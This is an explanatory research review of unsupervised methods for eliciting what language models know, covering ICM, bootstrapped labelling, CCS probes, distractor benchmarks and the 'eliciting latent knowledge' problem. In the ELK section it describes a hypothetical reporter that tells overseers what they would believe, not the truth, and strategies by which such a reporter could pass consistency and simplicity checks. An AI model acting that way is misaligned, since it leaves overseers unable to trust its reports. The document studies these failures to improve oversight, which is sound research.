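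ICM searches for a set of labels for a whole dataset such that the model can predict each label from all the others. The search doesn't read the model's activations. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it finds or put them in the model's prompt as examples.

### The score

Let D be a set of claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, each "True" or "False". The mutual predictability of D is

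P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

To calculate each term, ICM prompts the model with all the other labelled claims, followed by the claim xᵢ and the words "I think this Claim is", and takes the log of the probability that the model gives to yᵢ as the next word. The sum is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more predictable labels. Labels chosen by coin toss score badly because the other labels contain no information about the missing one. A model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per claim.

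Labelling every claim "True" scores well for a bad reason. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so after a long run of "True" the model predicts another one. ICM therefore adds a few logical rules. Two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ, and "response A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the full score is

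U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to speed up the search. At 50, one contradiction lowers the score only as much as a fall of 0.02 in P(D), so the penalty is weak. They found that many contradictions remained when the search used only the score, and added a separate step to repair them.

The rules matter more on some datasets than on others. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and the results were only moderately worse. The rule for maths problems still allows every solution to be labelled "False".

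### The search

A dataset of 1,000 claims has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM cannot score them all. It builds up a labelling one claim at a time:

1. **Start.** Choose a few claims at random, usually eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions. Labelling the whole dataset at the start often trapped the search in a poor solution, while starting with no labels gave almost random accuracy.
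2. **Propose a label.** Pick a claim and give it whichever label the model considers more probable given the current labels. The claim may already have a label, which lets the search correct early mistakes. Unlabelled claims with a logical connection to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. **Repair contradictions.** Take two claims whose labels conflict, try every consistent way of labelling them, and keep the best one if it raises the score. This comes before the decision to accept, so a correct new label can overturn older wrong ones.
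4. **Accept or reject.** Keep the change if it raises the score. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. With the published settings, the search accepts a 5-point loss 61% of the time at the first step but only about 2% of the time at the thousandth. When Wen and colleagues started from eight wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell moderately.

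### Four claims and two points of view

An invented example shows how truth and a character's beliefs can compete. Suppose the model has learned from its training text that people who label claims about animals are either biologists or people like Alice, who thinks that anything that swims is a fish and anything that flies is a bird. Both give their own view 95% of the time and slip up otherwise. Before it sees any labels, the model considers a biologist four times as likely as an Alice. Here are four ways to label four claims, with α set to 1 to keep the numbers simple:

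| Claim | Truth | Alice's belief | Right about whales, wrong about bats | All "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | False | True | False | True |
| Whales are mammals | True | False | True | True |
| Bats are birds | False | True | True | True |
| Salmon are fish | True | True | True | True |
| Mutual predictability | −0.21 | −0.24 | −3.56 | −0.04 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
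| Score | −0.21 | −0.24 | −3.56 | −1.04 |

Alice's labels are almost as predictable as the true ones. To predict her label for "Bats are birds", the model uses her other labels to infer whether they come from an Alice or a biologist. Each of her two labels for whales is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to come from an Alice, and her salmon label is equally likely from either. Together, the labels favour an Alice by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. The starting odds were 4 to 1 for a biologist, so the final odds are about 90 to 1 for an Alice. The model then gives her answer a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the true labels. With more claims, the starting odds would matter even less.

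The third labelling is logically consistent, but it scores badly because neither labeller would be likely to produce it. Mutual predictability can therefore exclude logically consistent labellings that do not match any pattern the model has learned.

For the last column, I assume instead that the model continues the run of identical labels and gives each "True" a probability of 0.99. This labelling has the highest mutual predictability, and only the contradiction about whales brings its score below the first two. If the search repaired that contradiction while "Bats are birds" was still labelled "True", the best repair would be to adopt Alice's answers for whales. The search would then stay with her labels, because whichever claim it picked next, the other three labels would make her answer the more probable one. It would never propose a move towards the true labels, even though they score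 slightly higher.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which they also interpret as a description length. It gives the model's starting odds more influence. Each label is predicted only from the ones before it, which gives the joint probability of the whole set. In the example, this keeps the truth four times as probable as Alice's view. But a minority who all give the same answers can still outscore a larger group whose answers vary. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while the other 70% divide equally among four other combinations of sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, although mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries.

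### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models, meaning models with no training beyond predicting text. The three main tasks were judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, checking solutions to school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses in Alpaca. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and Llama 3.1 70B for the others. ICM labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples for each task, and these are the accuracies on separate test questions:

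| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers without examples | about 60% | about 48% | about 50% |
| CCS | 63% | 67% | 53% |
| ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Crowdworkers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched correct labels on the first two tasks and beat labels from crowdworkers on the third. It did far better than CCS on TruthfulQA and Alpaca. This suggests that the model's predictions of labels contain information that negation consistency misses, but some of the difference may arise because ICM trains or prompts the model itself, while CCS only trains a probe.

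The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high. In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the rule applied there used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if they were both right or both wrong, and opposite labels otherwise. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, instead describes the rule as forbidding two different answers to the same question from both being correct. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. If the model knows that London is wrong, the rule used reveals that the other three are wrong too. This leak can't explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

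Wen and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of the labels was all that mattered. They compared ICM's labels, used as examples in the prompt, with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. ICM's labels always worked substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, which would mean that the errors in them follow a pattern too. That helps when the pattern is close to the truth, but a character's false beliefs also follow a pattern.

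ICM can exceed human labellers on tasks the model does better than they do. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators identified the man's post about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as training on correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that the base model was already about 75% accurate without any examples, so ICM may have added less than the comparison with humans suggests.

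### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment used ICM to train a chat assistant. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of responses from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and discarded the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs according to which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these pairs and used it to label the rest, then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

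They then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each reward model. A separate Anthropic reward model scored the responses of the assistant trained without human labels higher 60% of the time. Both assistants were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

Wen and colleagues found that human labels regained their advantage over ICM, on average, when they trained reward models based on a stronger model (Claude 4 Sonnet) with enough data (5,000 pairs). Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets on which most of the reward models performed close to chance. ICM can only bring out what a model has already learned, whereas correct labels can also teach it something new.

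### When the concept is not salient

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a case where it should fail. They built pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate a poem's quality with mentions of the sun.

They conclude that ICM cannot bring out a concept unless it is salient to the model. It also works poorly on long inputs, because many labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. For long inputs, they describe a version that splits the data into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group, and has it relabel the group left out. In their shorter account, they add that ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles.

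Salience is a more serious problem for finding knowledge than it appears from the poems. Nobody expects a model to guess an arbitrary preference, but a model might well know that a popular belief is false and still associate the question more strongly with the popular answer. The instruction to label claims as true or false may not be enough to determine whether the labels follow the model's knowledge or the popular answer.

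### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

Much simpler methods do about as well on these benchmarks. Shrivastava and colleagues separated ICM into its parts and tested them without optimising mutual predictability directly. Their main alternative, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, reuses the model's predictions as examples:

1. The model labels some of the training examples without seeing any labels.
2. Eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", go into a prompt, and the model labels a new set of examples.
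3. The new predictions go into longer prompts, with up to 128 examples, which the model uses to answer the test questions.

They also enforced logical consistency after each round. For Alpaca, this meant that exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" had to be true, which rules out labelling everything "False" as well as everything "True". The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model without examples and the same model with correct labels:

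| Labels | Used as examples in the prompt | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapped, with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Even random labels closed more than half of the gap, apparently because any examples help clarify the task and the answer format. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method has found hard-to-reach knowledge.

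Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM recalculates the prediction for every label each time it considers a change, so its total compute grows with the square of the number of labels. ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples.

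Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping also has the model predict labels from other labels, which tends to make them more predictable. Qiu and colleagues show that a simple form of bootstrapping approximates their coherence measure. But searching for the most predictable set of labels seems to add little on ordinary data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods, including bootstrapping, improved less or not at all. Bootstrapping also chooses equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, which suits balanced datasets better than unbalanced ones.

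A researcher can use the same idea to choose labels for a probe, by looking for a consistent labelling that a linear probe, trained on part of the data, can predict on the rest. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this performed about as well as CCS, and they think this is because both methods favour directions that separate the two groups by a wide margin. If so, searching the activations for mutually predictable labels is vulnerable to the same salient distractors as CCS.

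### Random labels and familiar opinions

Mutual predictability excludes labels unrelated to the claims' content, such as those from a coin toss. Distractors that appear in the text are harder to exclude. If every review that ends in "Banana" has the label "True", a model can learn that rule from the examples in its prompt and predict the remaining labels well. The poem experiment suggests that the search is unlikely to find such a rule unless the model already connects it with the task. Mutual predictability is less effective against features that are salient to the model from the start, and Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped labelling often follows them.

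A character's opinions can pass easily, and researchers have used ICM to recover them on purpose. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had ICM label survey questions as people from a given country or political party would answer them. They then gave the labels to a chat model as examples and tested it on other questions:

| Labels used as examples | US political opinions | Opinions in 13 countries |
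|---|---|---|
| ICM | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Majority answers from the surveys | 81.0% | 71.2% |

Equally accurate but less coherent labels gave results about eight points lower on both surveys. When asked about two opposite answers separately, the chat model also contradicted itself less often with ICM's labels than with the real survey answers. A group's opinions can therefore both be mutually predictable and satisfy negation consistency.

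The method worked less well for groups that the training text probably represents poorly. Accuracy for Nigeria was close to 50% at first and rose by more than thirty points after Mahbub and colleagues added four correct labels on questions where the model was least certain. How well a point of view's labels predict one another depends on both its coherence and its familiarity to the model, so an obscure character's point of view is easier to exclude than a typical voter's.

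Mahbub and colleagues named the group in the prompt, so their results don't show that ICM would follow a group's opinions when asked for the truth. Its behaviour on moral questions is more suggestive, because those prompts name no group. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that ICM agreed with crowdworkers on at least 81% of everyday moral judgements with each of four base models. It was less accurate at judging which of two situations was more pleasant, scoring 60% with Llama 3.1 8B. A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, an online post about ICM, ran a version of the method on moral dilemmas. It separated options favouring restraint and self-care from those favouring assertiveness and duty, a coherent division that nobody had asked for.

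On TruthfulQA, ICM mostly rejected popular misconceptions. When the same commenter asked the model to explain its labels there, it described one group as factually correct and scientifically supported and the other as myths and misconceptions. These results do not show that ICM can tell truth from common belief, because many writers have debunked these myths and a labelling that followed those writers would score just as well. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail where a false belief is consistent, salient and widely held.

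## Tests on data where another feature is more salient than truth

In a February 2026 study, Canavan and colleagues, largely the same team that had warned about salient false beliefs, built datasets that should be hard for unsupervised methods. Each dataset has a feature that might be more salient than the right answer. The study used these datasets to compare prompting methods, CCS, PCA and probes trained on easy labelled questions. Some methods avoided some of these features, but no method avoided all of them.

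### Why ordinary benchmarks are too easy

Ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish a method that finds truth from one that finds the most salient feature, because truth is usually the most salient feature in their data. A typical set of film reviews, for example, contains clear opinions, and the question in the prompt is about those opinions.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that their probe based on mutually predictable labels often scored very close to the supervised ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the correct labels. They warned that all their results came from "idealized conditions", in which the training sets were roughly balanced, no common feature was more salient than the right answer, and every question had an objective answer. A researcher who needs an unsupervised method can't check whether these conditions hold, because checking takes labels. Canavan and colleagues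 therefore built datasets that break each of them.

### The datasets and methods

The simplest dataset uses school maths problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model judges the claim that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. Canavan and colleagues made three versions, each with one added feature:

- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to agree with a user or an authority. The prompt mentions that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the two solutions.
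- **Punctuation.** One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense.** One solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

A random choice decides which solution gets the feature, so a method that followed only the feature would be right half the time.

The competing features in the other two datasets occur naturally. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for accuracy and political stance, which are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site, labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. For both datasets, the prompt specifies which feature the model should judge, and an unsupervised method has no other information about which one to find.

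These are the main methods in the comparison:

| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | How much more probable the model finds "True" than "False", with no examples in the prompt | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | The same, with the model's own earlier labels as examples | None |
| CCS and PCA | A probe on contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trained on number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two" | Easy questions only |
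| Supervised ceilings | Examples in the prompt, or a probe | Correct labels for the task |

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that, on ordinary benchmarks, easy-to-hard training closed 70% to 100% of the gap between a model with no training on the task and one trained on hard examples.

Canavan and colleagues used labels to make two choices about the unsupervised probes. They used the layer at which CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, and they used the correct answers to decide which end of a direction meant "true". Without labels, a researcher could make either choice badly, so the probes would probably do slightly worse than reported.

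### Which features the methods followed

All the tests with distractors used Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the prompt asks | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which solution is more correct | A professor's answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Which solution is more correct | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Which solution is more correct | Changed tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
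| Is the statement accurate? | Political leaning | Predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy, except with ensembles of PCA probes |
| Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | Predictions matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness, except with bootstrapped few-shot |

When the prompt was about political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods did well. They mostly found the same feature regardless of which one the prompt was about.

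An average drop of 10 points can hide a large effect. Suppose a method is 80% accurate on the original problems, and that with the professor in the prompt it follows his answer on a third of them. The method is then correct on 87% of the problems where the professor is right, but on only 53% of those where he is wrong. The average is 70%, only 10 points below the original accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor has the largest effect because his answer is the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the drop in accuracy. It would be better to measure salience separately, for example by the share of the variation in the activations that each feature accounts for. The drop also has another possible explanation. In ordinary text, a professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is evidence about the right answer. If the model's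 arithmetic leaves the answer uncertain, its estimate of the truth may reasonably move towards the professor's answer, and even a probe that tracked this estimate perfectly would then lose accuracy.

The results on LIAR are more worrying, because political leaning is uncorrelated with accuracy in that dataset and the prompt is explicitly about accuracy. Negation consistency does not help, since a probe that labels every left-wing statement true and every right-wing one false can still satisfy it.

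Even the easy-to-hard probe followed political leaning, although it was trained only on number comparisons. Salience in the training data can't explain this, since that data contained no politics. Perhaps the direction that separates true comparisons from false ones also separates political statements that the model represents as credible from those it doesn't. An 8-billion-parameter model may also encode little about whether the claims that PolitiFact checks are accurate, which would leave the probe with little to detect besides leaning. But the activations must contain some information about accuracy, because the ensembles of PCA probes matched accuracy better than leaning.

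Natural data can also contain distractors more mundane than politics. Another of the datasets, Ctrl-Z, consists of sequences of computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that unsupervised methods did poorly on this dataset even when half of the sequences were safe. They attribute this to salient features such as the length of the answer.

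### Combining many candidate probes

Truth may be among the few most salient features even when it is not the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which take a weighted sum of the scores of many probes. They used 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the leading principal components, and set the weights in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds probes to the ensemble one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. The negative weight flips probes that point the opposite way, so they don't cancel out the others.

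Agreement between probes is weak evidence that they track truth when they all respond to the same distractor. Suppose truth separates the two halves of each pair by 1 and political leaning separates them by 2, in independent directions. About 70% of random probes will then respond more to leaning than to truth. Once leaning dominates the ensemble, the agreement rule chooses each new probe's sign so that its response to leaning matches the ensemble's. The contributions from leaning add up, while those from truth have random signs and tend to cancel.

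The other scheme uses easy labels. It measures each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, subtracts 0.5, divides by 0.1, and makes the weight proportional to the exponential of the result. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one with an AUROC of 0.5. But if the other 255 probes in an ensemble of 256 are all at 0.5, together they still have 82% of the total weight. Probes whose scores vary more also have more influence at the same weight. Canavan and colleagues tried scaling all the probes to equal variance, but this made the ensembles worse on the problems with a professor, possibly because it gave many uninformative probes as much influence as the useful ones.

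The ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on LIAR but did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. Bootstrapped few-shot did the reverse. This is some evidence that truth can be among the candidates even when it is not the most salient feature. However, it doesn't give researchers a way to identify which candidate is truth, because they needed the correct labels to tell which method had worked on which dataset.

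A different rule for combining answers might do better than consensus. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify their shared misconceptions. It instead uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that favours answers more common than the respondents predicted. The paper applies this rule to training a model's output, so it is an open question whether the rule would help to choose among probes.

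### Easy labels, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Training one probe on the CCS loss and the labelled number comparisons together sometimes helped, but not reliably.

Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. On maths problems, CCS and PCA did about the same or better when every training solution was wrong than when half were wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right. When at least 99% of the training sequences in Ctrl-Z were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 on the 8B model.

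To test unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed political value judgements with maths solutions. The unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were roughly as confident about the political judgements as about the maths, and bootstrapped few-shot ended up labelling all the liberal answers as correct.

### Distractors or characters

Most of these tests concern distractor features. Punctuation and tense have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. The professor is a character, but the prompt states his answer, so a probe could track it by matching a number in the prompt to a number in one of the solutions. The experiments in which the prompt stated Alice's opinion had the same problem.

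Political leaning is harder to classify as a distractor or a persona feature. It is a distractor if a probe that labels left-wing statements true is detecting their subject or tone, and a persona feature if the probe is tracking what a left-wing partisan would say is true. The two give nearly the same labels on LIAR. The liberal answers that bootstrapping labelled correct look more like a character's opinions, since a committed liberal would give those labels, but so would a rule that labels anything liberal "True". Telling the two apart would require statements for which a partisan's beliefs and the text's political tone imply different labels, such as a claim that sounds left-wing but that most left-wing people reject.

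### Untested constraints and larger models

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation, which centres each group of similar pairs separately, but only on the maths problems with a professor. It did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA there, although it had clearly improved CCS when prompts stated Alice's opinion. The difference may arise because Alice's opinion was always one of the same two words, whereas the professor's answer is a number that changes from problem to problem, so there is no repeated word for the clusters to form around. They did not try the method on political leaning or toxicity, where it might still help.

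They did not test compound statements or any other consistency conditions more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping. Simple logical checks seem unlikely to expose the features added to the maths problems. A probe that always favours the professor's answer will accept exactly one of "Response 1 is more correct" and "Response 2 is more correct", and it will stay consistent if the two solutions are swapped. A probe that tracks extra punctuation will also stay consistent, because the exclamation marks move with the solution. Rewriting both solutions in the same style would remove the punctuation and tense features, but a researcher would have to suspect those features first.

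The study also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and it used bootstrapping instead of the full ICM search. Its distractor tests cover only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it is unclear whether a larger one would do better. Larger models seem to represent truth more consistently, but the clearest results with Alice came from Chinchilla, which is almost nine times as large.

No published study appears to have repeated these tests on larger models. The closest, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), examined 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. It used ordinary datasets without added distractors and trained its main probes on correct labels. Its results are still relevant to whether ensembles could help, because it measured how often two models make the same mistake.

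With difference-in-means probes on pairs of models, both probes labeled 9.1% of false claims as true on average, compared with the 5.4% expected if their errors were independent. The figure was only slightly lower for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (9.8%). Gorbett and colleagues note that the shared errors may come from shared misconceptions or from a shared tendency to label familiar-sounding text as true. Agreement between models therefore does not rule out that a claim is a popular false belief.

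They also tested how many of the shared errors a consistency check can find. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A shared error can be detected without labels if both probes accept both claims, because each probe's answers then contradict each other, but not if both probes accept the false claim and reject the true one. For logistic regression probes on three of the datasets, contradictions revealed 59% to 62% of the shared errors when training used one claim from each pair, but only 37% to 39% when training used both, which pushes a probe towards consistent answers.

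## Preferring the simplest feature

Several candidate features can pass the consistency checks, so a researcher needs another way to choose between them. One option is to use a simplicity prior and choose, among features that fit equally well, the one that takes the least to specify. Whether this favours truth depends on how the model stores truth and on what "simple" means.

### Is reporting the truth simpler?

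In an online discussion with Collin Burns about CCS, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center argued that if a single direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, reading that direction is much simpler than almost any way of computing answers that merely look true. He expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything cruder than such a computation. On this view, it matters little whether a method uses labels, because a supervised probe with a complexity penalty also relies on the model representing truth simply.

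Christiano considered it an open question whether "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss", a strategy of using everything the model knows to give whichever answer training rewards. The two strategies give different answers when training rewards a mistake. Christiano thought that reporting the truth was more likely than not to be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. But Christiano found it less clear why a model that understood things no human does would represent them simply as the truth of English sentences.

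Burns gave a probability of 75–80% that advanced models will represent truth accessibly, even for questions that no human can answer. Most of that probability depended on researchers being able to bring this about easily by changing the prompt or the training. Burns wanted to identify truth by using enough properties that only truth would have all of them, rather than relying on simplicity alone.

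The 2022 results do little to settle the question. Christiano pointed out that the supervised probes used for comparison were also linear, so comparing against them could not show how much of the truth a linear probe misses.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published a year before CCS, considers penalties meant to favour honest answers and describes a way for each to fail. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI's predictor takes a camera's video and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases that they can label themselves.

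Two reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera, then when asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better.

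Christiano and colleagues looked for a regulariser, meaning an extra penalty during training, that would fall more heavily on the human simulator:

| What the penalty falls on | Why it might exclude the human simulator | How the human simulator might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a whole model of human reasoning, while translation needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts | The predictor's concepts are so remote from human ones that the dictionary is longer than the model of a human |
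| Computation time | It has to reason about the video afresh, while translation reuses the predictor's work | The training questions need only easy reasoning, and looking things up in a huge predictor is slow |
| Use of the predictor's last results | It needs the finished video, while translation can stop once the diamond's fate is settled | What a person will believe is sometimes settled first |
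| Working with many predictors | It needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that produces one | It checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency across situations | It treats each video separately, so its answers may not fit together | It works out which answers will pass the checks |

Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million bits to specify (the numbers here are invented). If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, translation might take a thousand bits, so a complexity penalty selects the direct translator. If the predictor tracks only atoms, translation might take ten million bits, and the same penalty selects the human simulator.

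For the third row, suppose the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. The reporter can determine from the rigging what a person will believe, before the theft is decided. A penalty on using later results therefore rewards the reporter for answering "yes" early.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that some cheating strategy would always pass consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They were more hopeful about combining consistency with a penalty on computation, because keeping a false story consistent across many situations might take more computation than answering honestly. They also argued against this combination, but called that argument far from watertight.

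The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of the 197 proposals submitted to a contest for better ideas. One proposal required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up a fake picture faster each time, the human simulator's answer flips abruptly once the picture goes up too fast for the camera to catch, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. But if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers would not change smoothly either.

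These are worst-case arguments, in which a counterexample only has to be possible, so the table does not show that any of the penalties would fail in practice. But probing a language model introduces a problem that the diamond example lacks. In the diamond example, the reporter itself has to simulate the human, and a penalty on the reporter can detect the extra computation. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so it may already have computed what a person would say by the time the probe reads its activations. The probe then needs no extra computation to simulate the human, because truth and human opinion may each be represented by a single direction in the activations.

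### Small weights favour salient features

For a linear probe, the usual complexity penalty is on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that a distractor places the two halves of each pair at +4 and −4 along one coordinate of the activations, and truth places them at +1 and −1 along another. To give scores of about 0.98 and 0.02, the weighted sum inside the sigmoid has to reach +4 and −4:

| Feature | Positions | Weight needed | Squared weight | CCS loss if the weight is only 1 |
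|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | ±4 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Truth | ±1 | 4 | 16 | 0.072 |

The penalty is 16 times as large for truth as for the distractor. If the probe's weight is limited to 1, the distractor still gets confident scores, but truth gets 0.73 and 0.27. A weight penalty therefore favours salience, the property that already leads CCS to distractors.

Rescaling the activations so that every direction varies equally would remove this bias. Truth and the distractor would then need the same weight, so the penalty would be the same for both.

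The penalty still helps against coin-toss labels, because a probe can fit them only by using small accidental differences between texts, which requires large weights.

### Linear form

A probe restricted to a single direction can still fit many different labellings of its training questions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and 1,000 questions give only 2,000 texts. Unless the activations of those texts largely overlap, almost any labelling of the questions has some direction that fits it, giving confident, opposite scores to the two texts from each question. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem that any labelling can reach the lowest loss then applies to linear probes too, at least on the training questions. A probe that fits an arbitrary labelling would fail on new questions, so a researcher can detect it by holding some questions back from training.

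In the discussion between Christiano and Burns, a commenter gave an example in which many linear probes also pass on new wordings. Suppose a model stores each of d facts in its own coordinate, at +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can then give each coordinate a weight of +1 or −1, and all 2ᵈ such probes are linear and consistent under negation. With ten facts there are 1,024 probes, and each one's squared weights add up to ten, so a weight penalty cannot separate them. The commenter thought this exact arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and the other rejects.

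One plausible account of how truth comes to be represented linearly also seems to apply to characters. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. The same pressure should act on any beliefs that tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the Moon landings were fake is likely to endorse other conspiracy theories, so a direction for that outlook would also help prediction.

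The most direct evidence on characters comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, using general yes-or-no questions with known answers. To stop the probe from just tracking the answer the model was about to give, they included prompts that declare an "opposite day", when the model is supposed to answer wrongly. They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

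The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones on general questions, but it scored wrong answers as more factual on questions about chakras. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. CCS did better than chance when there was no prior conversation, but usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation.

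If one direction tracks truth in one context and a character's view in another, a preference for simple probes cannot separate the two features, because they have the same form and the same weights. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and some other direction may have kept tracking the truth throughout. Their result also contrasts with the finding that prompting a model to play historical figures hardly changed the scores of truth probes. Perhaps a role has more effect when the model's own earlier turns already express it.

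### How simply do stronger models encode truth?

Christiano's argument is weaker if models represent truth along many directions instead of one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of four models on statements of increasing difficulty. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer, but up to about the tenth layer they labelled negated statements backwards. From the middle layers onwards, they handled both kinds.

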